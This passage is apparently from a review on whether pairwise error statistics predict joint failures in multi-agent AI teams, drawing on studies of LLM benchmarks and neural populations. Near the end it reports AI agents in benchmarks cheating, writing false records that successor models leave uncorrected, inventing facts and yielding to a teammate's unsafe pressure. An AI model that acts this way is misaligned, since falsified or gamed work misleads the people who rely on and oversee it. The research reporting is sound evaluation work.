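The Gaussian copula reproduces every pair result, but its forecast of how often all ten agents fail together is more than twenty times too low. Under the copula, each agent has some chance of success on even the hardest task, so with enough agents at least one will almost always be right. In the common-shock model, 5% of tasks defeat every agent, so adding agents doesn't help on those tasks. Chen proves that the ratio of the common-shock model's all-fail rate to the copula's is exactly 1 for two agents and grows without limit as the number of agents increases.

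### Sixty-seven models, 330 problems

Chen looked for the same gap in real language models, using 67 models from 21 developers and 330 competition mathematics problems with no answer options. All 67 models missed the same 17 problems, a joint failure rate of 5.2%. Chen then estimated the tetrachoric correlation for each of the 2,211 pairs and simulated the whole group, which gave a forecast of 2.3%, or between seven and eight problems.

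The forecast depends heavily on the kind of correlation. Using the ordinary correlation between errors in place of the correlation between hidden scores gives a forecast of only 0.16% and makes the gap appear to be 32-fold. Chen reports making this mistake in an earlier version of the analysis.

Seventeen is a small count, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%. Even the low end is above the forecast, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The forecast is also uncertain, because no bell-curve scores could have had all the estimated pair correlations at once. Chen used the closest possible correlations, which lowered the average from 0.78 to 0.74 and probably made the gap look somewhat larger. Chen also tried a different copula, in which joint failures cluster more strongly, but its forecast was still only 2.6%.

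The gap between actual and forecast joint failure rates grew with the number of models. Chen drew 60 random groups of each size and forecast their joint failure rates from the average tetrachoric correlation. The actual rate was necessarily 1.0 times the forecast for two models, and it was about 2.5 times the forecast for all 67. For teams of three to five, the ratio should be near the low end of the growth Chen describes, about 1.3, so a forecast of 4% would correspond to an actual rate of about 5%. Pair statistics may therefore be accurate enough for many small teams, although the common-shock example shows that the gap can be large even with five agents. All of Chen's groups came from the same 67 models and the same problems, so the results for different group sizes are not independent evidence that the gap grows.

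On a harder set of 298 mathematics problems, all 67 models missed the same 13, or 4.4%. That rate was 8.3 times the forecast from the average correlation. Chen attributes the larger ratio to a lower forecast, since the models' failures were slightly less correlated than on the first set. With the first set's correlation, the ratio would have been 3.3.

The result for programming was similar but weaker. Eighteen models attempted 63 difficult competition problems, and all 18 failed on the same five (7.9%). That rate was 3.1 times the forecast from the average correlation but only 1.7 times the forecast from the full set of pair results. The latter forecast implies about three joint failures, and chance alone would produce a difference that large roughly one time in six.

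### The effect of answer options

Chen's results on graduate-level science questions depended heavily on whether the questions came with answer options. With options, 52 models attempted 130 questions, and no question was missed by all of them. Without options, all 18 models missed the same 10 of 79 questions, or 12.7%. The two figures cover different sets of questions and models, so they don't measure the effect of the format precisely. But on the questions and models common to both runs, average accuracy fell from 66% with options to 51% without them.

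The count of 10 also depends on the grading. A panel of five language models decided by majority whether each written answer matched the official one. If all five judges had needed to accept an answer, all the tested models would have failed together on 19 questions (24%). If one judge had been enough, they would still have failed together on three (4%).

Guessing explains at least part of the difference between formats. If none of the 52 models knows the answer to a four-option question and they all guess independently, the chance that every guess is wrong is 0.75⁵², or about one in three million. The joint failure rate can therefore be zero even if no model knows the answers to some questions. A rate of zero also doesn't mean that the team could have answered every question, because nobody could tell which guesses were correct.

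Real models do not guess independently. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen wrong options at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Agreement was higher for models from the same developer or of similar size. It was also higher for more accurate models, even those with different developers and designs.

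These figures describe what happens once both models are wrong, not how often that happens. Two models might rarely fail together but always give the same wrong answer when they do. Tieman and Markou measure both parts. Among the questions that at least one model gets wrong, they multiply the share that both get wrong by how often the two then give the same answer. If both are wrong on half of those questions and agree on 60% of that half, they share a wrong answer on 30% of the questions. How often wrong answers match matters to anyone who treats agreement as a sign of correctness, because disagreement among agents that are all wrong would warn of an error, while a shared wrong answer looks like a consensus.

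Kim and colleagues also studied larger groups by simulating a job market. Up to 20 firms each used a language model, picked at random, to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, whereas independent random rankings would have excluded only 0.3%. The models' rankings therefore overlap heavily across a large group, but the 20% is not a joint failure rate, because firms that all ranked the applicants perfectly would also reject the same 75%.

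### Hard questions as a common cause

The models in Chen's tests never interacted, so none of them can have caused another's errors. A common cause is enough to explain the results. In the common-shock model, every agent fails on some tasks, and on the rest the agents fail independently. This produces joint failures that can't be determined from the pair statistics alone, even though the agents don't interact.

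Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested this explanation more directly in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They asked 15 fairly small open models 529 questions whose numerical answers can only be estimated, and collected 2.51 million answers before the models communicated. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate of 100,000 for a true value of 1,000 is off by 2. They then split each error into the model's average error on that question and the individual answer's difference from that average.

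Within a team of copies of one model, the second part was almost uncorrelated between members, with correlations from −0.01 to 0.03, so on any given question the copies behaved as if they had answered independently. For the median model, differences between questions accounted for 91% of the variation in errors. Combining the answers of thirty copies reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%, because combining cannot cancel an error that every copy makes. If the same answers had been scattered evenly around the right value for each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

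Using different models helped, but not much. The errors in single answers from two different models correlated at 0.59, compared with 0.91 for two answers from the same model. By Fortuna and Bertalanič's calculation, thirty answers from different models are worth about 1.65 independent ones, and thirty from one model about 1.1. All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, but this tendency explained only about 17% of the error that depended on the question. With that tendency removed, the average errors of different models on each question still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69.

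Communication did not correct the shared errors either. Three rounds of debate brought the agents' answers closer together, shrinking the spread within teams by 93%, but the part of the error that depended on the question changed by a median of only 0.9%.

A mistake in the answer key can also make models fail together, because every model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their questions as possibly having a wrong official answer. Removing these questions changed the average shared error by only 5.3%, so mistakes in the key were not the main source of shared error.

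Chen reports no similar audit of the mathematics problems. The best of the 67 models solved only 83.6% of the first set, which seems low for problems at high-school competition level. The automatic grader may have rejected some correct answers. The actual count was only nine or ten problems above the forecast, so a few faulty answers or grading errors could explain much of the gap. The programming test had a better safeguard because Chen kept only problems for which the grader accepted a known correct solution.

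When agents do not interact, a tester often does not need to predict joint failures from pair statistics. Chen ran each of the 67 models alone on the same problems, and those results were enough to count the joint failures of any group. A tester who has every agent's result on every task can do the same. The main difficulty is collecting enough tasks to observe rare failures. Reducing those results to pair correlations saves no testing and discards the information about larger groups.

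### A test that pair statistics passed

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, used the same kind of Gaussian copula as Chen but found that it worked well. They gave 12 models 8,366 medical queries, and for each one the models had to judge whether a proposed answer was correct. Half of the proposed answers were. They estimated a separate correlation for each pair of models, averaging 0.55, and generated artificial errors from the fitted copula. The number of models wrong on the same query had nearly the same distribution in the artificial and real data. In both, nine or more models were rarely wrong together.

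The two results may not conflict. Turkmen and colleagues used fewer models, and Chen's gap was smaller in smaller groups. Turkmen and colleagues also used a yes-or-no format, in which a model that knows nothing would be right half the time, and Chen found no joint failures on science questions with answer options. Unlike Chen, Turkmen and colleagues compared the whole distribution. Cases where all 12 models fail are a tiny part of it, so a forecast of half the true rate for those cases could still look like a close match.

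Turkmen and colleagues also prove a limit on what larger teams can achieve if the Gaussian copula is correct. Suppose all models have the same error rate *e*, below one half, and every pair has the same hidden correlation *r*. As the number of models grows, the error rate of the best possible way of combining their answers approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*e*) / √*r*)

Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. With an error rate of 20% and a correlation of 0.55, even an unlimited number of such models would give the wrong joint answer on about 13% of questions.

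In the same model, the joint failure rate falls towards zero as the team grows. On a hard question, a few members will probably be right, but most may still be wrong, and without other information no way of combining the answers can reliably identify the correct ones. The copula's low forecasts of joint failure therefore do not mean that a large voting team would be accurate.

### Pairs of nerve cells

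Neuroscientists faced the same problem when they began recording many nerve cells at once. In any short interval each cell either fires or stays silent, much as an agent either fails or succeeds. In 2006, Schneidman, Berry and colleagues analysed 40 cells from a salamander's retina while it responded to films of natural scenes (*Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population*). Over intervals of 20 milliseconds, the correlation between two cells was usually weak, between −0.02 and 0.1 for 90% of the pairs. But ten of the cells fired together several times a minute, whereas independent cells would have done so about once every three weeks.

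To see whether the pair correlations could explain this, Schneidman and colleagues used a pairwise maximum-entropy model. Many sets of probabilities can agree with the same individual and pair results. The model chooses the most random of them, which has the highest entropy and adds no further structure. If *s*ᵢ is 1 when cell *i* fires and −1 when it is silent, the probability of a pattern is

*P* = (1/*Z*) exp(Σ *h*ᵢ*s*ᵢ + Σ *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ)

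The first sum has one term for each cell and the second has one for each pair. The researcher adjusts *h* and *J* until the model matches the measured firing rates and pair correlations, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Describing ten cells this way takes 55 numbers instead of 1,023, just as testing ten agents only singly and in pairs means testing 55 combinations instead of 1,023.

The pairwise model captured about 90% of the total correlation in groups of ten cells, so many weak pair effects can add up to a strong group effect, and pair measurements can sometimes reveal most of it. Schneidman and colleagues also tested a common-cause model, in which the cells respond independently to the same film, and it captured less of the correlation than the pairwise model in 232 of 250 groups.

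For the three agents that look independent in pairs, the maximum-entropy rule gives a joint failure rate of 0.1%, the same as full independence. This is a reasonable guess if the tester has no other information, but any rate from 0 to 1% is still possible. In the common-shock example, the rule gives 4.2% for three agents and about 0.4% for ten, while the true rates are 5.8% and 5.0%. These errors are nearly the same as the Gaussian copula's.

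Pairwise models of nerve cells can also fail when the cells share a common cause. Leen and Shea-Brown (2015), in *A Simple Mechanism for Beyond-Pairwise Correlations in Integrate-and-Fire Neurons*, found that a fluctuating input shared by many model neurons produces strong correlations that a pairwise maximum-entropy model cannot capture. *An analytically tractable model of neural population activity* (2010) describes the same effect in a model equivalent to the Gaussian copula. In that model, small changes in pair correlations can lead to large changes in the correlations among bigger groups, so a small error in measuring pairs can produce a large error in a group forecast.

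Good results in small groups also may not show whether a pairwise model will work in large ones. *Pairwise Maximum Entropy Models for Studying Large Biological Systems* (Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham, 2009) shows that the model will fit well when the number of cells multiplied by the average probability that a cell fires in one interval is far below 1. This holds whatever the true pattern of interactions, because three or more cells hardly ever fire together. While the product is that small, the model's error relative to a model of independent cells grows in proportion to the number of cells. The error may or may not level off in larger groups, and most recordings at the time came from groups too small to show whether it does.

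Testers of AI teams can use the same calculation to see when a pairwise model's good fit to a small team may not hold for a larger one. If agents fail on 1% of tasks, the product of team size and failure rate is 0.1 for a team of ten, and a pairwise model would probably describe that team's failures well even if it would be badly wrong for a team of 200. If agents fail on 20% of tasks, the product already reaches 1 with five agents.

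*The quality and complexity of pairwise maximum entropy models* (Olsen, Whitlock and Roudi, 2024) confirmed the concern using recordings of brain cells in freely moving rats. On a scale where 0 means no better than assuming the cells fire independently and 1 means a perfect description, the pairwise model scored close to 1 for the smallest groups but only about 0.2 for groups of around 40 cells. It still sometimes predicted fairly accurately how many cells would fire at once. A pairwise model can therefore be poor at predicting exactly which members of a group fail together but still be useful for predicting how many do.

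*On the sufficiency of pairwise interactions in maximum entropy models* (2015) is more favourable to pair models. It argues that they tend to work in networks whose members strongly influence one another, and finds that they approximate random networks of this kind surprisingly well. That may explain some of their successes in biology, but it gives little reason to expect them to work for agents that answer separately.

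One remedy is to add a single group-level measurement to the pair results. Tkačik, Marre and colleagues (2014), in *Searching for Collective Behavior in a Large Network of Sensory Neurons*, studied up to 120 retinal cells. For groups of 40 or more, they used both pair terms and a term that controls how many cells fire at once. Someone testing AI agents could likewise record how many agents are wrong on each task. For ten agents, this adds only eight independent numbers to the 55 from individual and pair results, and one of the eight is the joint failure rate. But collecting them requires results from all ten agents on the same tasks, so the forecast no longer relies only on pair results.

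## Does information theory find group structure that pairs miss?

Forecasting a group result from pair statistics requires a model, such as the Gaussian copula. Information theory requires no such model and can measure how strongly any number of agents depend on each other. It works for guesses and messages as well as right and wrong answers, and some researchers now use it to look for group structure in teams of AI agents.

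### Dependence in bits

Entropy, which came up earlier as a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, is also the average uncertainty about an outcome before you see it. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. Mutual information is how much learning one thing reduces the uncertainty about another:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) + *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*X*, *Y*)

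*H*(*X*, *Y*) is the entropy of *X* and *Y* together. As Pérez-Reche notes, mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only when *X* and *Y* are independent. In the earlier example of two models that answer the same 100 questions, learning model B's result removes 0.10 of the 0.81 bits of uncertainty about whether model A is right. Unlike Yule's *Q*, this number does not show whether the models tend to fail together or on different questions.

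Suppose one agent writes a distance in either miles or kilometres, at random, and a second agent reads it as either miles or kilometres, also at random. The job fails if exactly one of them uses miles, a rule called exclusive-or. Learning one agent's choice leaves the chance of failure at one half, so each choice alone has zero mutual information with the failure. Learning both choices tells us whether the job fails, so together they have 1 bit. This failure involves only two agents, so a pair test would find it easily.

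In a group of three agents, knowing what two of them did may not help you predict whether the group fails. Suppose each agent in a three-step pipeline reverses the sign of a number half the time, at random. Two reversals cancel, so the result is wrong only if the number of reversals is odd. The chance of failure stays at one half unless you know what all three agents did.

Even so, pair tests could predict this failure. A tester who fed known numbers into each handoff would see the reversals, notice that two cancel, and work out the rule for three. Experiments on pairs can therefore predict a failure that doesn't show up when observations from the full team are compared two at a time.

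The same pattern can appear in the errors of agents that have no contact with each other. In Chen's example, three models either never all fail together or all fail together on a quarter of tasks. The number of wrong models is always even in the first case and always odd in the second, but the mutual information between any two models' errors is zero in both.

### Four unknowns and three equations

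Mutual information does not distinguish between sources that repeat each other and sources that complement each other. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two letters. A reader needs only one letter if both contain the same plain message, but needs both if one contains an encrypted message and the other explains how to decrypt it.

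Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed splitting the information that sources give about a target into separate parts, a method called partial information decomposition. With two sources, A and B, there are four parts. Redundant information (*R*) is available from either source. Each source may also have unique information (*U*ₐ and *U*ᵦ) that the other lacks. Synergy (*S*) is available only from the two together. If *Y* is the target, then

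*I*(A; *Y*) = *R* + *U*ₐ

*I*(B; *Y*) = *R* + *U*ᵦ

*I*(A, B; *Y*) = *R* + *U*ₐ + *U*ᵦ + *S*

The left-hand sides can be measured, but three equations are not enough to determine four unknowns. Take the agent that releases a payment only when two reviewers both approve, and suppose each reviewer approves half the time, independently. Each verdict alone gives 0.311 bits about the payment, and the two together give 0.811. All of the following splits fit those numbers:

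| Redundant | Unique to each reviewer | Synergy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.311 | 0.189 |
| 0.123 | 0.189 | 0.311 |
| 0.311 | 0 | 0.500 |

The last row is Williams and Beer's answer. For each possible outcome, their measure takes the smaller of the two sources' information about it, then averages these values to get the redundancy. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) works through the same case with a different measure. It defines synergy as the most information anyone could disclose about the target without revealing anything about either source alone, which gives the 0.311 bits in the middle row.

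Only the difference between synergy and redundancy is the same in every row, at 0.189 bits. It is constant because, as Sevostianov and Feinerman (2024) show in *Synergy as the failure of distributivity*, subtracting the first two equations from the third leaves *S* − *R*. The whole therefore gives more information than the sum of its parts only when synergy exceeds redundancy.

Much of the disagreement about measures goes back to one example. Suppose A and B are independent fair coins and the target is both results side by side. Each coin gives 1 bit about the target, and together they give 2. Williams and Beer's measure counts 1 bit as redundant, and the equations then require 1 bit of synergy, although it seems natural to call all the information unique. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) criticised their measure early on and proposed a rival based on geometry.

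This example matters for AI teams because researchers often use the agents' own next moves as the target. If two agents ignore each other and each repeats its last move, the target is a copy of their current moves. Williams and Beer's measure would then assign up to 1 bit of synergy to agents that don't interact.

One remedy is to require that two sources share only as much information about such a copy as they have in common, which is none for independent coins. This works for two sources, but *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that with three, no decomposition can meet both this requirement and Williams and Beer's other conditions without some part becoming negative. Suppose three bits are related by exclusive-or, so that any two determine the third, and the target is all three. The target contains only 2 bits of information, but each one shares 1 bit of information with the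 other two combined, which makes three separate parts of 1 bit each.

Sevostianov and Feinerman attribute the contradiction to treating information like overlapping sets. In exclusive-or, neither of the first two bits overlaps with the third, yet together they contain all of it, which cannot happen with ordinary sets. Their decomposition drops the set-theory rule that forbids this and is consistent for three variables.

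Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to the decomposition and find no consensus on which is best. The number of parts also grows quickly, from 4 with two sources to 18 with three, 166 with four and 7,579 with five. Riedl and Rosas consider the full decomposition impractical for six or more variables, so a study of ten agents needs a simpler method.

### One number for the whole group

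*Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2019) proposed O-information, which needs no target variable and treats all members alike. It equals total correlation minus dual total correlation, both of which measure the total dependence among members. Total correlation is the sum of the members' separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole group. Dual total correlation is the entropy of the whole group minus the sum of the uncertainty that remains about each member once all the others are known. O-information is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy does.

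The table gives the values in bits for three agents that each say yes half the time.

| Pattern of answers | Total correlation | Dual total correlation | O-information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All three always agree | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| The number of yeses is always even | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Two questions, one with each of the last two patterns | 3 | 3 | 0 |

In the last row, redundancy and synergy cancel, so the O-information is the same as for three independent agents. Riedl and Rosas therefore advise researchers to also report a measure of total dependence, such as total correlation.

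O-information is always zero for two variables, and *Quantifying high-order interdependencies on individual patterns via the local O-information* (2021) points out that it is also zero for a group made up of separate pairs. A nonzero value is therefore evidence of dependence beyond such pairs. But its sign does not show whether the group fails together more often or less often than expected.

The three agents in the earlier example are each wrong on 10% of tasks and look independent in pairs. If all three never fail together, the O-information is −0.002 bits. If they fail together on 1% of tasks, ten times the rate for independent agents, it is −0.06 bits. Both values count as synergy, although the first team is less likely than independent agents to fail together and the second is more likely. Both are also tiny, because information measures average over all tasks and rare failures contribute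 little. Counting joint failures directly is a better way to test for them.

Synergy also does not prove that agents interact, because a shared environment can produce it. Pérez-Reche describes a model in which variables never affect each other and depend only on a shared, randomly changing environment. The environment produces only redundancy if its influence on the variables is constant and its fluctuations follow a bell curve, but it can produce synergy if its influence varies over time.

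### Ten agents and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) reports the most detailed test on language models. Ten agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, and their numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They cannot send messages or see each other's guesses, and they do not know how many others are playing.

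Agents that think alike usually get stuck. If the target is 237, ten identical agents may alternate between guessing 23 each, which totals 230, and 24 each, which totals 240. The group succeeds only if some agents guess differently, for example if three guess 23 and seven guess 24. In preliminary runs with 3 to 15 agents, each additional agent lowered the odds of success by about 8%.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended always guessing the middle of the remaining range. The second prompt also gave each agent a persona, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer who likes classical music. The third kept the personas and also told agents to think about what the others might guess and to complement them. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts.

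Riedl used three tests to look for group structure. The first, emergence capacity, measures the median synergy across the 45 pairs of agents, using each pair's current guesses as the sources and their next two guesses as the target.

The second, the practical criterion, asks whether the group's current error predicts its next error better than the individual guesses do. If *V* is the difference between the group's total and the target, *V*′ is the same difference in the next round, and *X*ₖ is agent *k*'s current guess, the score is

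*I*(*V*; *V*′) − Σ *I*(*X*ₖ; *V*′)

A positive score suggests synergy among two or more agents but doesn't show how many are involved. A negative score is inconclusive because the sum can subtract the same shared information up to ten times.

The third test measures how much more information three agents' guesses give about the group's next error than the guesses of the best pair among them.

These estimates need a correction because small samples make random data appear to contain information. Riedl reduced each guess to "high" or "low", so a trio has eight possible states. If all the guesses and errors were coin flips, fifteen rounds would still give a trio an apparent 0.4 bits on average, and a pair 0.2. Riedl therefore corrected each score by subtracting the median score from shuffled data. One shuffle swaps guesses between agents within each round, which removes any lasting roles. The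 other rearranges the rounds in short blocks, which disrupts the order of events.

| Result | Plain prompt | Personas | Personas, and told to consider the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant pair synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Practical criterion above zero | yes (*p* < 0.001) | yes (*p* < 0.001) | yes (*p* = 0.02) |
| Trio's information about the next error | about 0 | about 0 | clearly positive |
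| Trio's gain over its best pair | slightly positive (*p* = 0.026) | about 0 | about 0 |

Overall, synergy was higher than in the shuffled data, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from some of the *p*-values. Only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the practical criterion at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance. The positive result comes from combining many small differences across 600 groups. All ten agents also receive the same feedback. After "too high", they all tend to guess lower, so the group's error may predict its next error even if no agent adapts to another.

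The result for pair synergy depended on the analysis. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three levels instead of two and removed simple time trends, the first two prompts showed synergy and the third did not (*p* = 0.99). When Riedl instead compared the results with those of simulated agents that only follow the recommended strategy, only the third prompt showed synergy (*p* = 0.025). Riedl considers the second analysis stricter.

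Some of the pair synergy may also come from the problem with copies. The block shuffle in the correction moves all agents' rounds together, so it breaks up each agent's own habits as well as any coordination between agents. Habits that persist from round to round could then look like synergy. Removing time trends reduces this effect but may not eliminate it.

Riedl also tested whether group structure was linked to success. Games that succeed end early and leave less time for coordination to develop, so this analysis used only the first ten rounds and reweighted the data to account for the 23% of games that had already ended. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but their interaction did, with a coefficient of 0.24 (*p* = 0.014). More synergy was associated with more success in groups that also had more redundancy.

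This fits Riedl's view that a good team needs both a shared aim and different roles. But Riedl randomized the prompts, not the amount of synergy, so the successful groups may have differed in other ways. A separate analysis of whether the third prompt improved success by increasing synergy was inconclusive (*p* = 0.053).

### Did a third agent add anything?

The trio results bear most directly on whether pairs are enough. With the third prompt, trios gave information about the group's next error, but no more than their best pair did. Riedl attributes this to the game's design, in which agents see only the group's result and so can adjust to that result but not to particular teammates. Agents that talk to each other might develop structure that this game could not reveal.

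We can conclude very little from the absence of a gain with personas alone, because those trios gave about zero information about the next error, so there was nothing for a third agent to add to. The plain prompt result is harder to interpret, because the gain was slightly positive even though the trios' total information was also about zero. Riedl attributes the gain to chance correlations and oscillation rather than lasting coordination.

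A positive gain would not have proved synergy among three agents either, because the third agent may know something the other two do not. The table compares three cases in which each agent holds one random bit. The last column applies the earlier dividend formula, which subtracts the contributions of single agents and pairs, to the information values.

| Target | Trio's information | Best pair's information | Gain over best pair | Third-order dividend |
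|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three bits, which are independent | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| The parity of three independent bits | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One bit that all three agents hold | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The gain over the best pair is the same for three separate pieces of information as for pure three-way synergy. The dividend distinguishes those two cases, but it is the same for three-way synergy as for three copies of one bit. Rosas and colleagues describe the general problem, which is that measures built from alternating sums stop reflecting the balance of synergy and redundancy once there are four or more variables (here, the three bits and the target). Reporting both numbers would distinguish these three simple cases, although real teams may mix them.

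Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, running 100 groups with each prompt. For three of them (Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3), a test that combined all groups found significant gains from trios. These gains are hard to interpret because the test differs from the one used for the GPT-4.1 results above, and because the trios' total information was not significant with Qwen3. Still, they mean that the lack of a gain with GPT-4.1 may not apply to other models. All five models date from 2025 or earlier.

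Qwen3 agents also had a failure of their own. When their feedback seemed contradictory, for example because 8 had been too low and 9 too high, some kept reconsidering and never produced a guess, instead of concluding that the other agents' guesses had changed. Riedl reduced the problem by telling them to repeat their last guess if they had reconsidered it more than once. Two agents would probably be enough to reveal this failure, since one partner's changing guesses can make the feedback look contradictory.

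Riedl measured pairs within full groups of ten, where each agent guesses in response to feedback that all ten helped shape. A developer would therefore have to run the whole team to get these measurements, as with the Shapley interaction index. Riedl did not test whether pairs playing the game alone could predict how groups of ten would do.

### A shared definition of synergy

Riedl and Rosas argue more broadly for using information decomposition to study AI systems. They point out that researchers use "synergy" to mean different things, such as a team beating independent agents or parts of a neural network affecting one another, which makes their claims hard to compare. They propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task.

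Under this definition, synergy is different from a team's gain over its best member. Suppose three agents each know one of three unrelated facts that a report needs. The team will do much better than any of them alone, but all the information is unique and none is synergistic. If an agent drops out, the team keeps redundant information but can lose synergistic information completely.

They respond to the objection that simpler measures would be enough by agreeing that those measures are useful, but say the decomposition clarifies what a simpler measure captures, even when nobody can calculate every part. They also advise researchers to report how many sources the measured synergy involves, compare it with the synergy in suitably shuffled data, and check it with a second redundancy measure that could disagree with the first.

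Riedl's experiment only partly meets that last standard. The second measure defines redundancy as the smaller of the two sources' total information. In the example of two independent coins, it gives the same 1 bit as Williams and Beer's measure, so agreement between the two measures does not rule out the problem with copies.

A group can meet their definition of emergence without having any structure that pairs miss. The payment agent's two reviewers, for example, have synergy about the payment, and a test of those two would reveal it. Riedl and Rosas describe pairwise synergy as "blind to high-order" structure, and they say Riedl found synergy in "agent pairs, not triplets". Their other two main examples also involve two sources at a time: pairs of components inside language models, and a person working with one AI. These examples support using the decomposition to describe how two sources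 combine, but they provide little evidence about larger groups.

### Finding coalitions from pair links

Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, use mutual information to find which agents belong together. They record each agent's hidden state (the activity inside its neural network) and calculate the mutual information between every pair. This gives a graph with stronger links between agents whose hidden states depend more on each other. An algorithm then splits the graph where the links are weakest.

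In the main experiment, twelve small neural networks formed three groups of four, each made up of two pairs. Agents earned rewards for choosing the same action as the rest of their group and a bonus for matching their partner. The first split separated one group cleanly from the other two in four of five runs, and further splits found all six pairs in every run. When two agents swapped groups during training, rewards soon returned to their earlier level, but the graph showed the new groups in all five runs.

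Berg and colleagues also trained twelve agents separately, four on each of three fixed rules. Agents with the same rule chose the same action 98.4% of the time, so sorting them by behaviour gave three groups. The graph of hidden states didn't show these groups, with links only 1.01 times as strong within them as between them. Berg and colleagues take this as evidence that their method detects real coupling and not just similar behaviour.

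However, that test gave every agent its own random inputs. When all the agents received the same inputs, the three groups appeared in the graph. In the main experiment, members of a group also shared inputs, because they received the same randomly chosen target each round. They sent no messages and could not see each other's choices, so the shared targets were the only apparent way for their hidden states to depend on each other within a round. The links therefore seem to reflect a common cause, and independent inputs would probably have removed them too. Berg and colleagues caution that mutual information cannot by itself distinguish interaction from common input.

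They also acknowledge that a graph of pairs can miss higher-order synergy. Suppose each of three agents has a hidden state of a single bit, and the number of ones is always even. Any two agents would look independent, so the graph would have no links between them, even though any two states determine the third. The recordings would still contain this pattern, so the total correlation and O-information of all 220 trios in a group of twelve agents could be calculated without new runs.

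## Which observed failures of AI teams need three or more agents?

A failure seen in a team of ten agents may need only two of them, or even one. Rerunning the task with smaller groups would show directly how many it needs, but few researchers have done this, and we usually have to infer the number from the design of the experiment. Predicting a failure can take fewer agents than producing it, because some failures appear only in large groups but follow from how a single agent responds to others.

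### Failures that one or two agents can show

Cemri and colleagues (2025) produced the best-known classification of team failures. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that they studied more than 200 recorded runs of seven multi-agent frameworks and found 14 types of failure. Poorly specified tasks and roles accounted for 42% of the failures, misalignment between agents for 37%, and weak checking of results for 21%. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) puts the accompanying dataset at more than 1,600 annotated runs.

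The failure types listed in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) are defined by what went wrong, not by how many agents were involved. Several could occur with one agent, such as repeating a step or stopping too early. Others need two, such as withholding information or ignoring a teammate's input. None requires three by definition, though some of the recorded failures may have involved three.

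The failure types also depend on how the agents are connected. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that Cemri's runs came from systems whose agents share a workspace and a coordinating program. Some failures, such as losing the conversation history, do not arise in the same way when each agent keeps its own records.

In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) split each of 32 puzzles between two agents so that neither half was enough to solve it, then compared the pair's score with that of one agent given the whole puzzle. Of the 11 models tested, the weakest lost roughly half of their solo score when working in pairs, and the strongest also lost some.

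In many of the failed conversations, an agent invented a fact, neither agent asked for what it was missing, or neither combined their two halves of the information before answering. Often the second agent accepted the answer without recomputing it. Instructions aimed at all four problems recovered about 38% of the loss, so at least part of the loss came from how the agents communicated rather than from their reasoning ability. Sun and colleagues have not tested whether this pattern holds with three or more agents.

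As in Hanabi, a model's score with a copy of itself did not predict well how it would score with a different partner. On a scale from 0 to 1, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87 and two copies of GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.35. Averaging these gives a forecast of 0.61 for a pair with one of each, but that pair scored 0.73.

*PARLEY* (Hernandez and Wilson, 2026) also used only pairs. In one of its four tasks, one agent sees a sequence of four abstract symbols and describes it to a second agent, which has to place the symbols without seeing the target. Pairs of GPT-4o agents succeeded in 34% of attempts at this task and 60.5% of the 400 attempts across all four tasks. They often repeated an approach that had already failed. Some of the failures, such as misreading the picture, would probably also occur with a single agent.

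Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, scored 19 models one at a time on 240 tasks. Each model worked in a team of two to five, with one teammate scripted to cause trouble, for example by pushing for an unsafe shortcut. Only tasks that the model could solve alone counted towards its score. Scores were 20 to 47 points lower when the scripted teammate caused trouble than when it behaved well.

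The flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed at least 93% of the tests of resisting unsafe pressure and reporting misconduct. They fully passed only 14% of the negotiation tests, mostly because they gave in to a pushy teammate's weaker offer. Two agents are probably enough to produce most of these failures, since the pressure comes from a single teammate. This is an inference from the script, because some teams also had up to three other members.

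One set of tasks needs only one live agent. The tested model takes over a session in which a weaker model has already cheated or written a false record. The tested model sees only the weaker model's messages and files, which a tester can save and reuse. The flagship models passed 81% of these takeovers, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. In 44 of the 56 coding takeovers they failed, the final code still contained the cheat.

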